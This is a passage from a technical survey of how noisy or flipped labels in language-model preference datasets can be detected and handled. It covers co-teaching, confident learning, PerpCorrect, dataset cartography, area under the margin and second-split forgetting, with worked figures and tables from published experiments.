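Cho and colleagues also use the model being trained to judge the labels it is trained on. They begin with ordinary DPO because early margins are unreliable. They say that their weights for "clean", "flip" and "tie" are not calibrated probabilities, so a flip weight of 0.7 does not mean that p is 0.7.

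### When to keep, reverse or drop a label

Suppose a developer does have a good estimate of p. Count an update in the right direction as +1 and an equally large one in the wrong direction as −1. Keeping the label then has an expected value of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If p is the probability that the label is wrong, keeping the label is worth 1 − 2p on average, reversing it is worth 2p − 1, and dropping the pair is worth zero. Reversing is better than keeping only when p is above one half. At a p of 37%, keeping the label is worth 0.26, about a quarter of the value of a label that is certainly right. At 69%, keeping it is worth −0.38 and reversing it +0.38. Near one half, neither choice teaches the model much.

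The two updates are equally large only at the first step of DPO. Xu and colleagues calculated the level at which margins stop growing, and that level falls as wrong labels become more likely. Over a full run, a doubtful label should therefore produce a smaller final margin as well as a weaker initial push.

On this scoring, either keeping or reversing the label is always at least as good as dropping the pair. That changes if a wrong update does more harm than a right one does good. If it does twice as much harm, keeping the label is better than dropping the pair only when p is below one third, and reversing it is better only when p is above two thirds. Between those values, the developer should drop the pair. Dropping is also sensible when the estimate of p is poor.

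Nahum and colleagues trained classifiers on their datasets to compare reversing labels with dropping them. Reversing worked better for labels that the language models contradicted with high confidence, but dropping worked better for randomly selected labels, most of which were presumably right.

None of this applies to contested pairs such as the tea pair, for which p has no meaning.

### A limit on detecting flips from one annotation

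Even knowing exactly how people judge a pair may not be enough to tell whether its label has been corrupted. Luo and colleagues prove this for a setting in which annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and some of their labels are then reversed. The detector is given one label per pair and the pair's true margin d, which is the difference in reward between its two responses. Before the label is observed, the probability that it was reversed is set at 50%.

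An intact label favors the better response with probability sigmoid(|d|). A reversed label favors the weaker response with the same probability. The best the detector can do is to call a label reversed whenever it favors the weaker response. This fails when an annotator happened to choose the weaker response, since an intact label then looks reversed and a reversed one looks intact. The error rate is therefore

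1 / ( 1 + exp(|d|) )

and no other rule can achieve a lower one. The last column below applies it to a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, with 160,800 pairs, as if every pair had the same margin.

| True margin | Intact labels that favor the better response | Lowest possible error rate | Expected mistakes in 160,800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80,400 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 43,200 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 19,200 |
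| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1,100 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.0006% | 1 |

The error rate for a pair with margin |d| shrinks roughly as exp(−|d|), so the expected number of mistakes among n pairs with margins of at least |d| is at most about n × exp(−|d|). Keeping that bound below one requires margins above log n, which is about 12 for HH-RLHF. Luo and colleagues prove that a detector recovers every flip with near certainty in a large dataset if all margins are somewhat above log n. If a fixed share of pairs stays below some constant margin, the chance of recovering every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows.

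Human preferences are usually much less clear-cut. If every pair had the same margin, 75% agreement between two annotators would imply a margin of about 1.8 and a lowest possible error rate of 15%. Real datasets mix clear pairs with close ones, so only some flips are easy to find.

The true margin shows which response is better, but even a detector given that margin cannot determine whether a label favoring the weaker response is corrupted or intact. This matters for training because at a margin of 1, 27% of intact labels favor the weaker response, and reversing all of them would train the model as if everyone agreed. Luo and colleagues note that only close pairs carry information about how large the margins are, and that flipped labels among those pairs distort any estimate of margin size.

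In practice, nobody knows the true margin, which makes close pairs harder still. Pukdee and colleagues show that a model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin. For a close pair, even a small error can put the wrong response ahead. With one label and one model, a developer may be unable to tell which response is better, let alone whether someone reversed the label.

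Assuming equal odds makes the detector's task easier than it usually is, because few datasets have half of their labels reversed. For a lower flip rate e, the earlier formula applies with sigmoid(|d|) in place of the model's accuracy. A label for the weaker response is then more likely reversed than not only when |d| exceeds log((1 − e)/e). This threshold is 2.2 for a flip rate of 10% and 2.9 for 5%. For pairs below the threshold, flagging nothing makes the fewest mistakes, but it misses every reversed label among them.

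The proof also assumes that pairs are independent and that each label is either fully intact or fully reversed. If reliability can lie in between, one label is not enough to estimate it, even for a clear pair. Collecting several labels per pair can avoid the theorem's limit, which applies only when each pair has one label.

Flipped labels on clear-cut pairs can be found in favorable conditions. In simulations, Luo and colleagues reversed 5% or 10% of labels, all on pairs with margins of at least 3.5. Their method learns a separate reliability weight for each pair during training. It flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct.

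### Does low noise make disagreement better evidence of label error?

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that when label noise is low, a model's strong disagreement with a label "is more likely to indicate label noise than model error". They train models that score individual steps of reasoning. To label a step, they sample eight continuations from it and mark the step correct if any reaches the right answer. A language model then filters out continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step, and their argument applies to the low noise that remains. They do not test the claim directly.

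The formula implies the opposite. When 30% of labels are wrong, a label that the model contradicts is probably wrong only if the model is more than 70% accurate. When 5% are wrong, the model must be more than 95% accurate. The filtered labels matched human judgments on only 67% to 71% of steps. With about 30% of labels wrong, a moderately accurate model could well be right in most disagreements. So the claim may hold for this data, but the reason would be that the noise is high.

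Strong disagreement is better evidence of a wrong label than mild disagreement, because a model may be much more accurate when it is confident. Nahum and colleagues found that when their ensemble contradicted a label with over 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. But they didn't train their models on the labels being tested, whereas Xie and colleagues use a model trained on the labels it revises. They replace a label with the model's score whenever the two differ by more than a threshold. They lower this threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 over three rounds, so the last round also changes labels on mild disagreement.

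This procedure raised their average F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, from 44.3 to 57.4. The gain is possible even if most of the contradicted labels were right, because replacing a label of 1 with a score of 0.7 is an improvement when the label has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Luo and colleagues tested this more directly. They reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 UltraFeedback preference pairs, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and flagged the labels that the model clearly contradicted. Between 24% and 50% of the flags were correct. At every flip rate, the method caught 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other pairs, so its flags must have been least reliable when the fewest labels were reversed. The true share of correct flags is probably somewhat higher, because some of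 the apparent false alarms may be errors that UltraFeedback already contained.

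## How well do label-error detectors work on preference data?

Flagging every label that a trained model contradicts produces many false alarms, so researchers have built more careful detectors, at first mostly for image classification. These detectors rely on neural networks' tendency to learn patterns that many examples share before memorizing individual exceptions.

### Why wrong labels tend to have high loss

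When most multiplication pairs in a dataset are correctly labeled, training on them pushes the network away from an isolated wrong product such as 418. The network can fit such an error only by memorizing it, which takes longer. Until then, the mislabeled pair's loss stays high, so a developer can look for wrong labels among the pairs with the highest loss.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) bases its method on the claim that deep networks learn "clean and easy pattern in the initial epochs" (passes through the training data), even when some labels are wrong. But correctly labeled examples can also be hard, as in the wing pair, where the correct label contradicts a popular misconception. A network can also learn errors early if they share a pattern, such as a bias toward longer answers.

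### Co-teaching

Han and colleagues train two networks at once. For every batch of examples:

1. Both networks compute their loss on each example.
2. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates on the examples that the other one picked.

The networks keep nearly all of each batch at first. Over ten epochs, the share they keep falls steadily to one minus the noise rate, so that they drop wrong labels before memorizing them. With 20% wrong labels, they keep 90% of each batch at epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 on.

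The exchange matters because a network that picked its own training examples would keep any wrong labels it had already begun to fit. Han and colleagues compare this to students who overlook mistakes in their own exam papers but spot them in a classmate's.

The method assumes that the developer knows or can estimate the noise rate, that the networks are fairly reliable early in training, and that they make different mistakes. In the experiments, the two networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights.

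Han and colleagues randomly changed half of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to other digits. Test accuracy was 66% with ordinary training and 91% with co-teaching. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 94% and 97%, and two methods that estimate how labels get corrupted did slightly better than co-teaching.

The result at 50% noise doesn't carry over to preference pairs. With ten digits, the errors spread over nine wrong labels at about 6% each, so the right label is still by far the most common. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so reversing half of all labels at random leaves no information about which response is better.

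### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method behind Cleanlab, the tool that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
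3. Count an example as a likely error if the classifier's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often each true class receives each wrong label, then remove the suspect examples and retrain.

Separate thresholds help when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others. If its confidence averages 0.9 on images labeled "leopard" and 0.6 on images labeled "jaguar", a higher score is needed to suggest that an image is really a leopard than to suggest that it is really a jaguar.

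The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. A leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each error is the same for every leopard. For preference pairs, the natural classes are "first response is better" and "second response is better". If the responses are in random order, these classes are unrelated to content, so the method in effect assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a reversed label.

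The two thresholds will then be about equal as well. If the classifier gives the recorded choice an average probability of 0.7, the method flags pairs in which the classifier gives the rejected response at least 0.7. On preference pairs, confident learning is therefore nearly the same as taking a model that has not seen the label and flagging every pair where its prediction strongly contradicts that label.

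Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find label errors exactly under certain conditions, even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off. They acknowledge that the task is hard because it requires separating the model's errors from label errors.

### Collaborative reward modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapt co-teaching to train two reward models together. At the start of each epoch, they sort the pairs from the largest reward gap to the smallest, so that both models see easy pairs first. Within each batch, each model selects low-loss pairs for the other to train on. After training, they keep whichever model does better on held-out data.

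Labels in HH-RLHF were reversed at random at rates of 0%, 20% or 40%, and the models were set to drop 20%, 20% or 30% of each batch, respectively. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark.

| Training method | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
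| One model, easy pairs first, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models that filter for each other, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The full method raises accuracy by 10 to 11 points at every noise level. But a single model trained on the easy pairs first, with no pairs dropped, gets about two thirds of that gain. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method finds wrong labels.

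Zhang and colleagues also measured detection directly. With 40% of labels reversed, they flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, and 83% of the flagged pairs did have reversed labels. With an ordinary reward model, the figure was 78%, so the second model and the sorting added only five percentage points.

The 83% also depends on how common the errors are. Out of every 1,000 pairs, the method flagged 332 of the 400 reversed labels and 68 of the 600 others. If it flagged the same share of each group when 10% of labels were reversed, it would flag 83 reversed labels and 102 others, and 45% of its flags would be correct.

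Filtering may also lower accuracy on difficult pairs. RewardBench's Chat Hard category contains pairs meant to be difficult to judge. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels reversed, accuracy in this category was 44.1% for the ordinary model and 34.9% for the full method. On another dataset, Skywork-Reward, it was 59.0% and 54.2%. The full method still raised overall accuracy by 9 to 10 points in both cases. We would expect this pattern if the filter removed hard pairs along with mislabeled ones, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

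### PerpCorrect

Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, reverse suspicious labels instead of dropping the pairs. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. Each pair gets the score

PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected)

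A positive score means the chosen response is less likely per token under the model than the rejected one, so the label is suspect. Because the average includes the prompt, a long prompt with short responses pulls the score toward zero.

Before preference training, this score was useless as a detector. Kong and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset called Golden HH and scored the pairs with Llama 2 7B. The scores of intact and reversed pairs overlapped so much that they could not tell them apart. PerpCorrect therefore trains a surrogate, a copy of the model that serves only to find wrong labels:

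1. Train the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs with trusted labels.
2. Score the whole dataset and fit two bell curves to the scores, one for intact labels and one for reversed labels. The curves mirror each other around zero, because reversing a label changes the sign of its score.
3. Add the pairs with the most extreme scores to the surrogate's training data, after reversing the labels of those with the highest scores. Retrain, score the dataset again, and repeat.
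4. Reverse every label whose score lies above the point where the two curves cross.

If the curves have their centers at −m and +m and a standard deviation of s, and a share e of labels is reversed, they cross at

s² / (2m) × log( (1 − e) / e )

With m and s both equal to 1, the cutoff is 0.20 when 40% of labels are wrong and 1.10 when 10% are. The rarer the errors, the stronger a contradiction has to be before the method reverses a label.

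The table shows how often the final model ranked test pairs correctly after training on randomly reversed labels.

| Dataset and method | 10% reversed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH, DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Golden HH, PerpCorrect then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| OASST1, DPO | 66.9% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| OASST1, PerpCorrect then DPO | 71.3% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

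These improvements are large and need few trusted labels. On Golden HH with 40% of labels reversed, Kong and colleagues reached 81% with 10 trusted pairs, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. But Golden HH appears to be unusually easy. If 50 examples are enough to separate chosen from rejected responses so well, the two groups probably differ in some obvious and consistent way. For comparison, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF labels ranked only 68% to 72% of that dataset's test pairs correctly.

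### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Pan and colleagues use it in SelectiveRM, a method for training reward models. It works on single responses labeled good or bad, not on pairs. One distribution contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j is

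cost = (distance between the meanings of i and j)² + loss of the prediction for j against the label of i

A match is better if the two responses have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only part of the data and leaves out the labels whose matches would be worst. If a response is labeled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for all the most similar responses, that label will probably be left out. Pan and colleagues recommend leaving out a share of the labels equal to the noise rate, which they estimate with Cleanlab.

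They reversed 20% of the training labels and measured the mean squared error of the model's scores on unaltered test data.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Best competing method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without similarity of meaning | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
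| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM has the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead over the best competitor is small. Most of its improvement remains when it ignores meaning and only leaves out labels that fit the predictions poorly. The experiment measures how well the reward model scores responses, not what share of the reversed labels the method found.

SelectiveRM assumes that responses with similar meanings deserve similar scores. This assumption often fails for factual answers. In the multiplication pair, 408 and 418 are nearly identical as text, but only one is correct.

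### Random flips and errors on close pairs

Pan and colleagues argue that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, but they reversed labels at fixed rates regardless of the prompt. The other experiments above reversed labels in much the same way. Random flips are convenient because the researcher knows which labels changed, but they are less reliable as ground truth if the dataset already contains errors, since reversing a wrong label makes it right.

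Random flips also make detection easier, because many of them fall on pairs where one response is clearly better and a reversed label stands out. Human errors probably cluster on close or confusing pairs.

Suppose a dataset has 500 clear pairs and 500 close ones, with 200 wrong labels in total. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones on clear pairs, and 20% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones on close pairs.

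| Where the 200 errors fall | Errors caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| At random: 100 clear, 100 close | 110 (55%) | 70% |
| Mostly on close pairs: 20 clear, 180 close | 54 (27%) | 56% |

Both rows use the same detector and have the same overall error rate, but the detector catches only half as many errors when they cluster on close pairs.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared types of noise in a controlled experiment. They trained a large reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and generated wrong labels in three ways:

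- **Random noise** reverses every label with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** picks the better response with a probability that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so errors are most common when the rewards are close.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each response's reward and then prefers the higher total. This also produces more errors on close pairs.

Gao and colleagues then trained a smaller model with DPO on summaries and dialogues. At the same noise rate, random, stochastic and Gaussian noise did about the same harm. They then dropped every pair on which the true rewards gave the better response less than an 80% chance of winning, which removed more than half of the data. This filtering improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise rate. It did not help against random noise, because random errors are as common on clear pairs as on close ones.

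This filter ignores the recorded label, so it removes close pairs whether or not they are mislabeled. It also uses the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't have. The experiment still shows that a remedy can work on one type of noise and do nothing for another. Loss-based detectors do best on clear pairs, so they probably have the opposite weakness.

Label errors can also be systematic. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) added labels that favored longer or more harmful responses, then tested cDPO and rDPO, two training losses designed for random flips. Neither was consistently better than ordinary DPO. With 5% harmful labels, rDPO produced less harmful responses than DPO, with a harmfulness score of 3.38 against 3.51, but with 15% it produced more harmful ones, at 3.96 against 3.67. cDPO's responses were more harmful than DPO's at 5% and less harmful at 15%. The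 paper did not test detectors, but biased labels share a pattern that a model can learn early, so a filter that keeps low-loss pairs may well keep the mislabeled ones.

### Confirmation bias

Suppose 60 of 100 similar pairs favor the longer response and 40 favor the shorter one. A reward model trained on them learns to favor length, so its loss is highest on the 40. If training then drops the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, every remaining pair favors the longer response, and the model becomes more confident with each update. This happens whether the 40 labels were errors, a minority's taste, or the only correct labels in the group.

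Zhang and colleagues call this confirmation bias. In their experiment with 40% of labels reversed, a single model that filtered by its own loss reached 67.6%, while one that kept every pair but saw easy ones first reached 71.5%. Ordinary training reached 64.4%, so self-filtering can still help more than it hurts.

This risk is greater with PerpCorrect, because it reverses labels and then trains the surrogate on them. If the surrogate initially favors the misconception in the wing pair, PerpCorrect could reverse the label and strengthen that preference through training. The trusted pairs can prevent this only if they happen to cover the topic.

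### Does a second model solve the problem?

A second model helps when its mistakes differ from the first one's. The networks in co-teaching started from different random weights, which gave them some independence, but two reward models built on the same language model start with the same learned information and errors. Both may have a high loss on the wing pair, in which case neither passes it to the other for training.

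The benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose each model wrongly rejects a share m of the correct pairs, and their errors have a correlation of r. The share of one model's mistakes that the other repeats is then

m + r × (1 − m)

If each model's error rate m is 10% and their errors are independent, the second model repeats 10% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured among AI judges from three companies, it repeats 60%. Reward models may have a different correlation, but sharing a base model is unlikely to lower it.

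Zhang and colleagues also paired models from different families, without reversing any labels. Among models with 3 billion parameters, two Llama models scored 77.6% on RewardBench, two Qwen models 77.2%, and one of each 78.8%. Among larger models, the Llama pair scored 81.2%, the Qwen pair 86.2%, and the mixed pair 85.1%. At both sizes, the mixed pair scored 1.4 points above the average of the two same-family pairs. Mixing families may help slightly, but these figures measure final accuracy, not how many mistakes the models shared. A misconception common in pretraining text could affect both families.

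### What a high detector score justifies

A high score means a label conflicts with what the model has learned elsewhere. That is a good reason to check the pair before others, and perhaps to give it less weight until someone does. It doesn't justify reversing the label, because the wing pair can score as high as the multiplication pair.

A developer can estimate how often the flags are right by having careful judges check a random sample of flagged pairs from the same dataset. Precision measured on randomly flipped labels is a poor substitute, because real errors are likely to differ in both rate and kind. If the judges find that 70 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, the true share among all flagged pairs is probably between 61% and 79%. Reversing every flagged label would then correct about 70 labels in every hundred and corrupt about 30. Those 30 are likely to include hard pairs that the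 model had the most to learn from.

Raising the threshold may not protect those pairs, because a firmly held misconception also produces high scores.

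## Can training dynamics separate wrong labels from hard examples?

At a given training step, the multiplication pair, whose label marks a wrong product as better, can have the same high loss as the wing pair, whose correct label contradicts a popular misconception. But their losses may have changed differently before that step, and may change differently after it. Several methods therefore use training dynamics, the record of how a model's prediction on one example changes during training. Researchers developed most of these methods for classification, and few have tried them on preference pairs.

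### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that a model gives to an example's recorded label after each epoch. They summarize this record with two numbers:

confidence = (1/E) × Σ p_e

variability = √( (1/E) × Σ (p_e − confidence)² )

Here p_e is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label after epoch e, and E is the number of epochs. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. Confidence is therefore low when the model firmly prefers a different label.

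Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. On four language datasets, most examples were easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. A smaller group was hard to learn, with low confidence and low variability, because the model consistently gave the recorded label a low probability. Examples with high variability are called ambiguous, but this means only that the model's prediction kept changing, and people may still agree on the label.

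To test whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabeled, Swayamdipta and colleagues used WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two possible fillings. As with a preference pair, a wrong label is the other option. They reversed 1% of the labels, all on easy-to-learn examples, and retrained the model. A simple classifier given only confidence could tell reversed labels from intact ones perfectly on a balanced test set. Given only variability, the classifier had an F1 score of 70%.

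They then ran this classifier on the original data. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous to a human reader, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

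Low confidence is therefore a warning sign, but the classifier missed many natural errors and did much worse on them than on planted ones. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples have a problem, that is about 5,200 examples, compared with about 21 among the flagged ones. For SNLI, the same calculation gives about 19,000 missed and 11,000 found. These are rough estimates, since each percentage comes from at most 50 examples.

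### Useful examples with low confidence

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained new models on selected thirds of WinoGrande, then tested the models on held-out WinoGrande examples and on WSC, a similar, independently built test.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC (out of distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
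| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the hard-to-learn third of the data produced a better model on WSC than training on the whole dataset. The 0.4-point gap between hard-to-learn and ambiguous examples is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that one group is better. On a question-answering dataset, training on the hard-to-learn third again beat training on the full data out of distribution, at 83.3% against 81.7%.

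This seems to contradict the finding about label errors, but the relabeling test covered only the 31 most suspicious examples, while the training experiment used about 13,000. Most labels in that larger group must have been right, because a model trained mainly on reversed labels would have learned to choose the wrong option. A developer who dropped the whole group to remove its errors would lose many of the most useful examples.

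Examples can also have low confidence when people disagree about the label. SNLI records several people's labels for some examples, and annotators often disagreed on those where the model had low confidence. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about how much people disagreed.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, try to separate hard examples from wrong ones with a different average. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The margin is the logit of the recorded class minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over epochs:

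AUM = (1/T) × Σ ( z_recorded − highest other z )

Here z is a logit and T is the number of epochs. A photo of a bird labeled "dog" has a negative margin for most of training, because the correctly labeled bird photos have more influence on the model. A photo of an uncommon dog breed may also start with a negative margin, but its margin eventually rises as the model learns from other dog photos.

A negative AUM alone is not enough to call a label wrong. When Pleiss and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM. They therefore find a cutoff for each dataset by planting errors:

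1. Move a small random sample of images into an invented extra class. Every label in this sample is now wrong.
2. Train until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, before the network has memorized difficult examples.
3. Take the 99th percentile of AUM among the planted errors, and flag every other image at or below it.
4. Repeat with a different sample, to check the images that served as planted errors the first time.

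When many labels were wrong, at least 90% of the examples the method flagged were mislabeled, and it found at least 90% of all mislabeled examples. It did worst on CIFAR-100 and another dataset with many classes when few labels were wrong. On the original CIFAR-100, removing the 13% of images it flagged lowered test error by 1.2 percentage points.

### Second-split forgetting

A network can eventually memorize both wrong labels and hard examples. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) study when it forgets them. They randomly split a dataset in half and train on the first half until the network classifies every example correctly. They then train on only the second half while continuing to test the network on the first. An example's second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly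 again.

One study compares three kinds of difficult example. Mislabeled examples have a randomly chosen wrong label. Rare examples come from groups with very few members. Complex examples belong to groups that need more data or a more elaborate rule to learn. On a synthetic dataset, the network forgot mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it never forgot complex ones.

This is probably because examples in the second half affect the three kinds differently. The second half contains many correctly labeled birds, which push the prediction for a mislabeled bird back toward "bird". It contains almost nothing like a rare example, so the prediction for that example only drifts. For a complex example, it contains others from the same group, which support its label. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model. They also prove that the model eventually forgets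 rare examples, so mislabeled and rare examples can only be told apart if training on the second half stops at a suitable point.

A similar difference appeared with real images. Maini and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with the simpler digits of MNIST, and changed 10% of the labels. Many correctly labeled photos took as long to learn as mislabeled examples, but the network retained those photos and forgot the mislabeled examples.

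AUC measures how well a method detects wrong labels. It is the probability that a randomly drawn mislabeled example looks more suspicious than a randomly drawn correctly labeled one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results with 10% of labels changed.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to learn, first half | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Share of epochs correct, first half | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
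| Total probability of recorded label, first half | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Forgetting time, second half | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Maini and colleagues summarize the CIFAR-10 result as 0.94 for forgetting time against 0.58 to 0.90 for first-half measures. That range leaves out a first-half measure that scored 0.947 in their table. This measure is equivalent to cartography's confidence, except that it is summed over epochs instead of averaged. On CIFAR-100, the share of epochs in which an example was classified correctly also did better than forgetting time. But combining learning and forgetting gave the best result on all three datasets, so forgetting adds information.

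An AUC of 0.94 still leaves many false alarms. If the scores of wrong and right labels followed two equally wide bell curves, about a third of the most suspicious 10% of labels would actually be right.

The strongest evidence for using forgetting to protect hard examples comes from data-removal experiments by Maini and colleagues. Removing the CIFAR-10 images that took longest to learn lowered test accuracy more than removing random images did. Removing the images that the network forgot fastest did less harm than random removal, and improved accuracy when the labels were noisy. So the correctly labeled images that forgetting time flagged tended to be ones the model didn't need.

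The method also found errors in text. Maini and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of a sentiment dataset and then the other. They list ten sentences that BERT had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second half, and all ten were mislabeled. For example, "Lacks depth" was labeled positive.

Forgetting time depends on the learning rate in the second half. A large network can learn the new data without forgetting any of the old if the rate is very low, but it may forget all the old data if the rate is very high.

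### Three preference pairs as an example

For a preference pair, the natural substitute for the probability of the recorded label is sigmoid(margin), where the margin is either a reward model's reward gap or DPO's implicit reward margin. Confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation of this probability across several saved checkpoints. AUM is the average margin across those checkpoints, because each pair has only one alternative to the response labeled as preferred.

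The table gives invented margins for the multiplication pair, the wing pair and the tea pair. For the tea pair, some readers want the short answer and others want the long one. A pair counts as lost at the first checkpoint in the second half of training after which its margin stays negative.

| | Multiplication pair (mislabeled) | Wing pair (hard) | Tea pair (contested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins, first half | −2, −2, −1, +0.5 | −2, −1.5, −1, +0.5 | −1, +1.5, −1, +1 |
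| Confidence | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Variability | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AUM | −1.13 | −1.00 | +0.13 |
| Margins, second half | −0.5, −1.5, −2 | +0.4, +0.2, −0.1 | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| Lost at | First checkpoint | Third checkpoint | Not lost |

The first-half measures set the tea pair apart but barely distinguish the other two. Forgetting distinguishes them, but only because the numbers are based on the assumption that the second half contains many correct multiplications, which train the model away from 418, and few pairs related to airflow. If the second half also contained a dozen pairs that reward familiar but wrong explanations in physics, the model might forget the wing pair just as quickly.

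With DPO, a developer has to keep measuring margins against the original reference model during the second half. Switching to a new reference at the halfway point would reset every margin to zero, losing the differences that built up in the first half.

The planted errors used with AUM also need a different design, because pairs have no extra class to put them in. A developer can reverse labels instead, but should do so only in pairs whose labels careful judges have confirmed. If the developer reversed the labels of a random sample and 20% of the labels were already wrong, a fifth of the planted "errors" would be correct. The 99th percentile of their AUM values would then fall among the well-learned pairs, and the rule would flag almost the whole dataset.

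### Tests on preference data

No published study appears to have tested second-split forgetting, or AUM with planted errors, on preference pairs with known label errors. A convincing test would use pairs whose labels had been checked and compare how quickly the model forgot the mislabeled ones with how quickly it forgot those that were correctly labeled but hard for it. Two studies have mapped preference data using training dynamics, but neither measured how many labels in each region were wrong.

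Zhang and colleagues, who trained the paired reward models described in the previous section, calculated the mean and variance of each pair's loss across epochs. They call pairs with low loss "robust", pairs with high loss and low accuracy "non-robust", and pairs with high variance and near-random predictions "ambiguous". They then trained reward models on half-sized subsets of HH-RLHF from each group and used those reward models to train language models. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with reference answers. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points.

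| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | +19.1 | +46.6 |
| Full dataset | +7.0 | +19.6 |
| Non-robust half | −9.7 | +14.0 |
| Ambiguous half | −22.1 | +5.3 |

This is nearly the opposite of the WinoGrande result, where the low-confidence and ambiguous thirds did best. One plausible reason is that HH-RLHF has more wrong labels. WinoGrande's creators had validated its labels carefully, whereas an AI arbitrator judged about 15% of HH-RLHF's labels to be wrong. Another is that the ambiguous half contains many near-ties. Zhang and colleagues inspected it and found that people struggled to tell some of the responses apart. The tests also differ, because WSC has checkable answers, while a GPT-4 judge may favor the same qualities that made the robust pairs easy to learn. The result is a reason for caution about training only on difficult preference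 pairs, but it doesn't show that those pairs are mislabeled.

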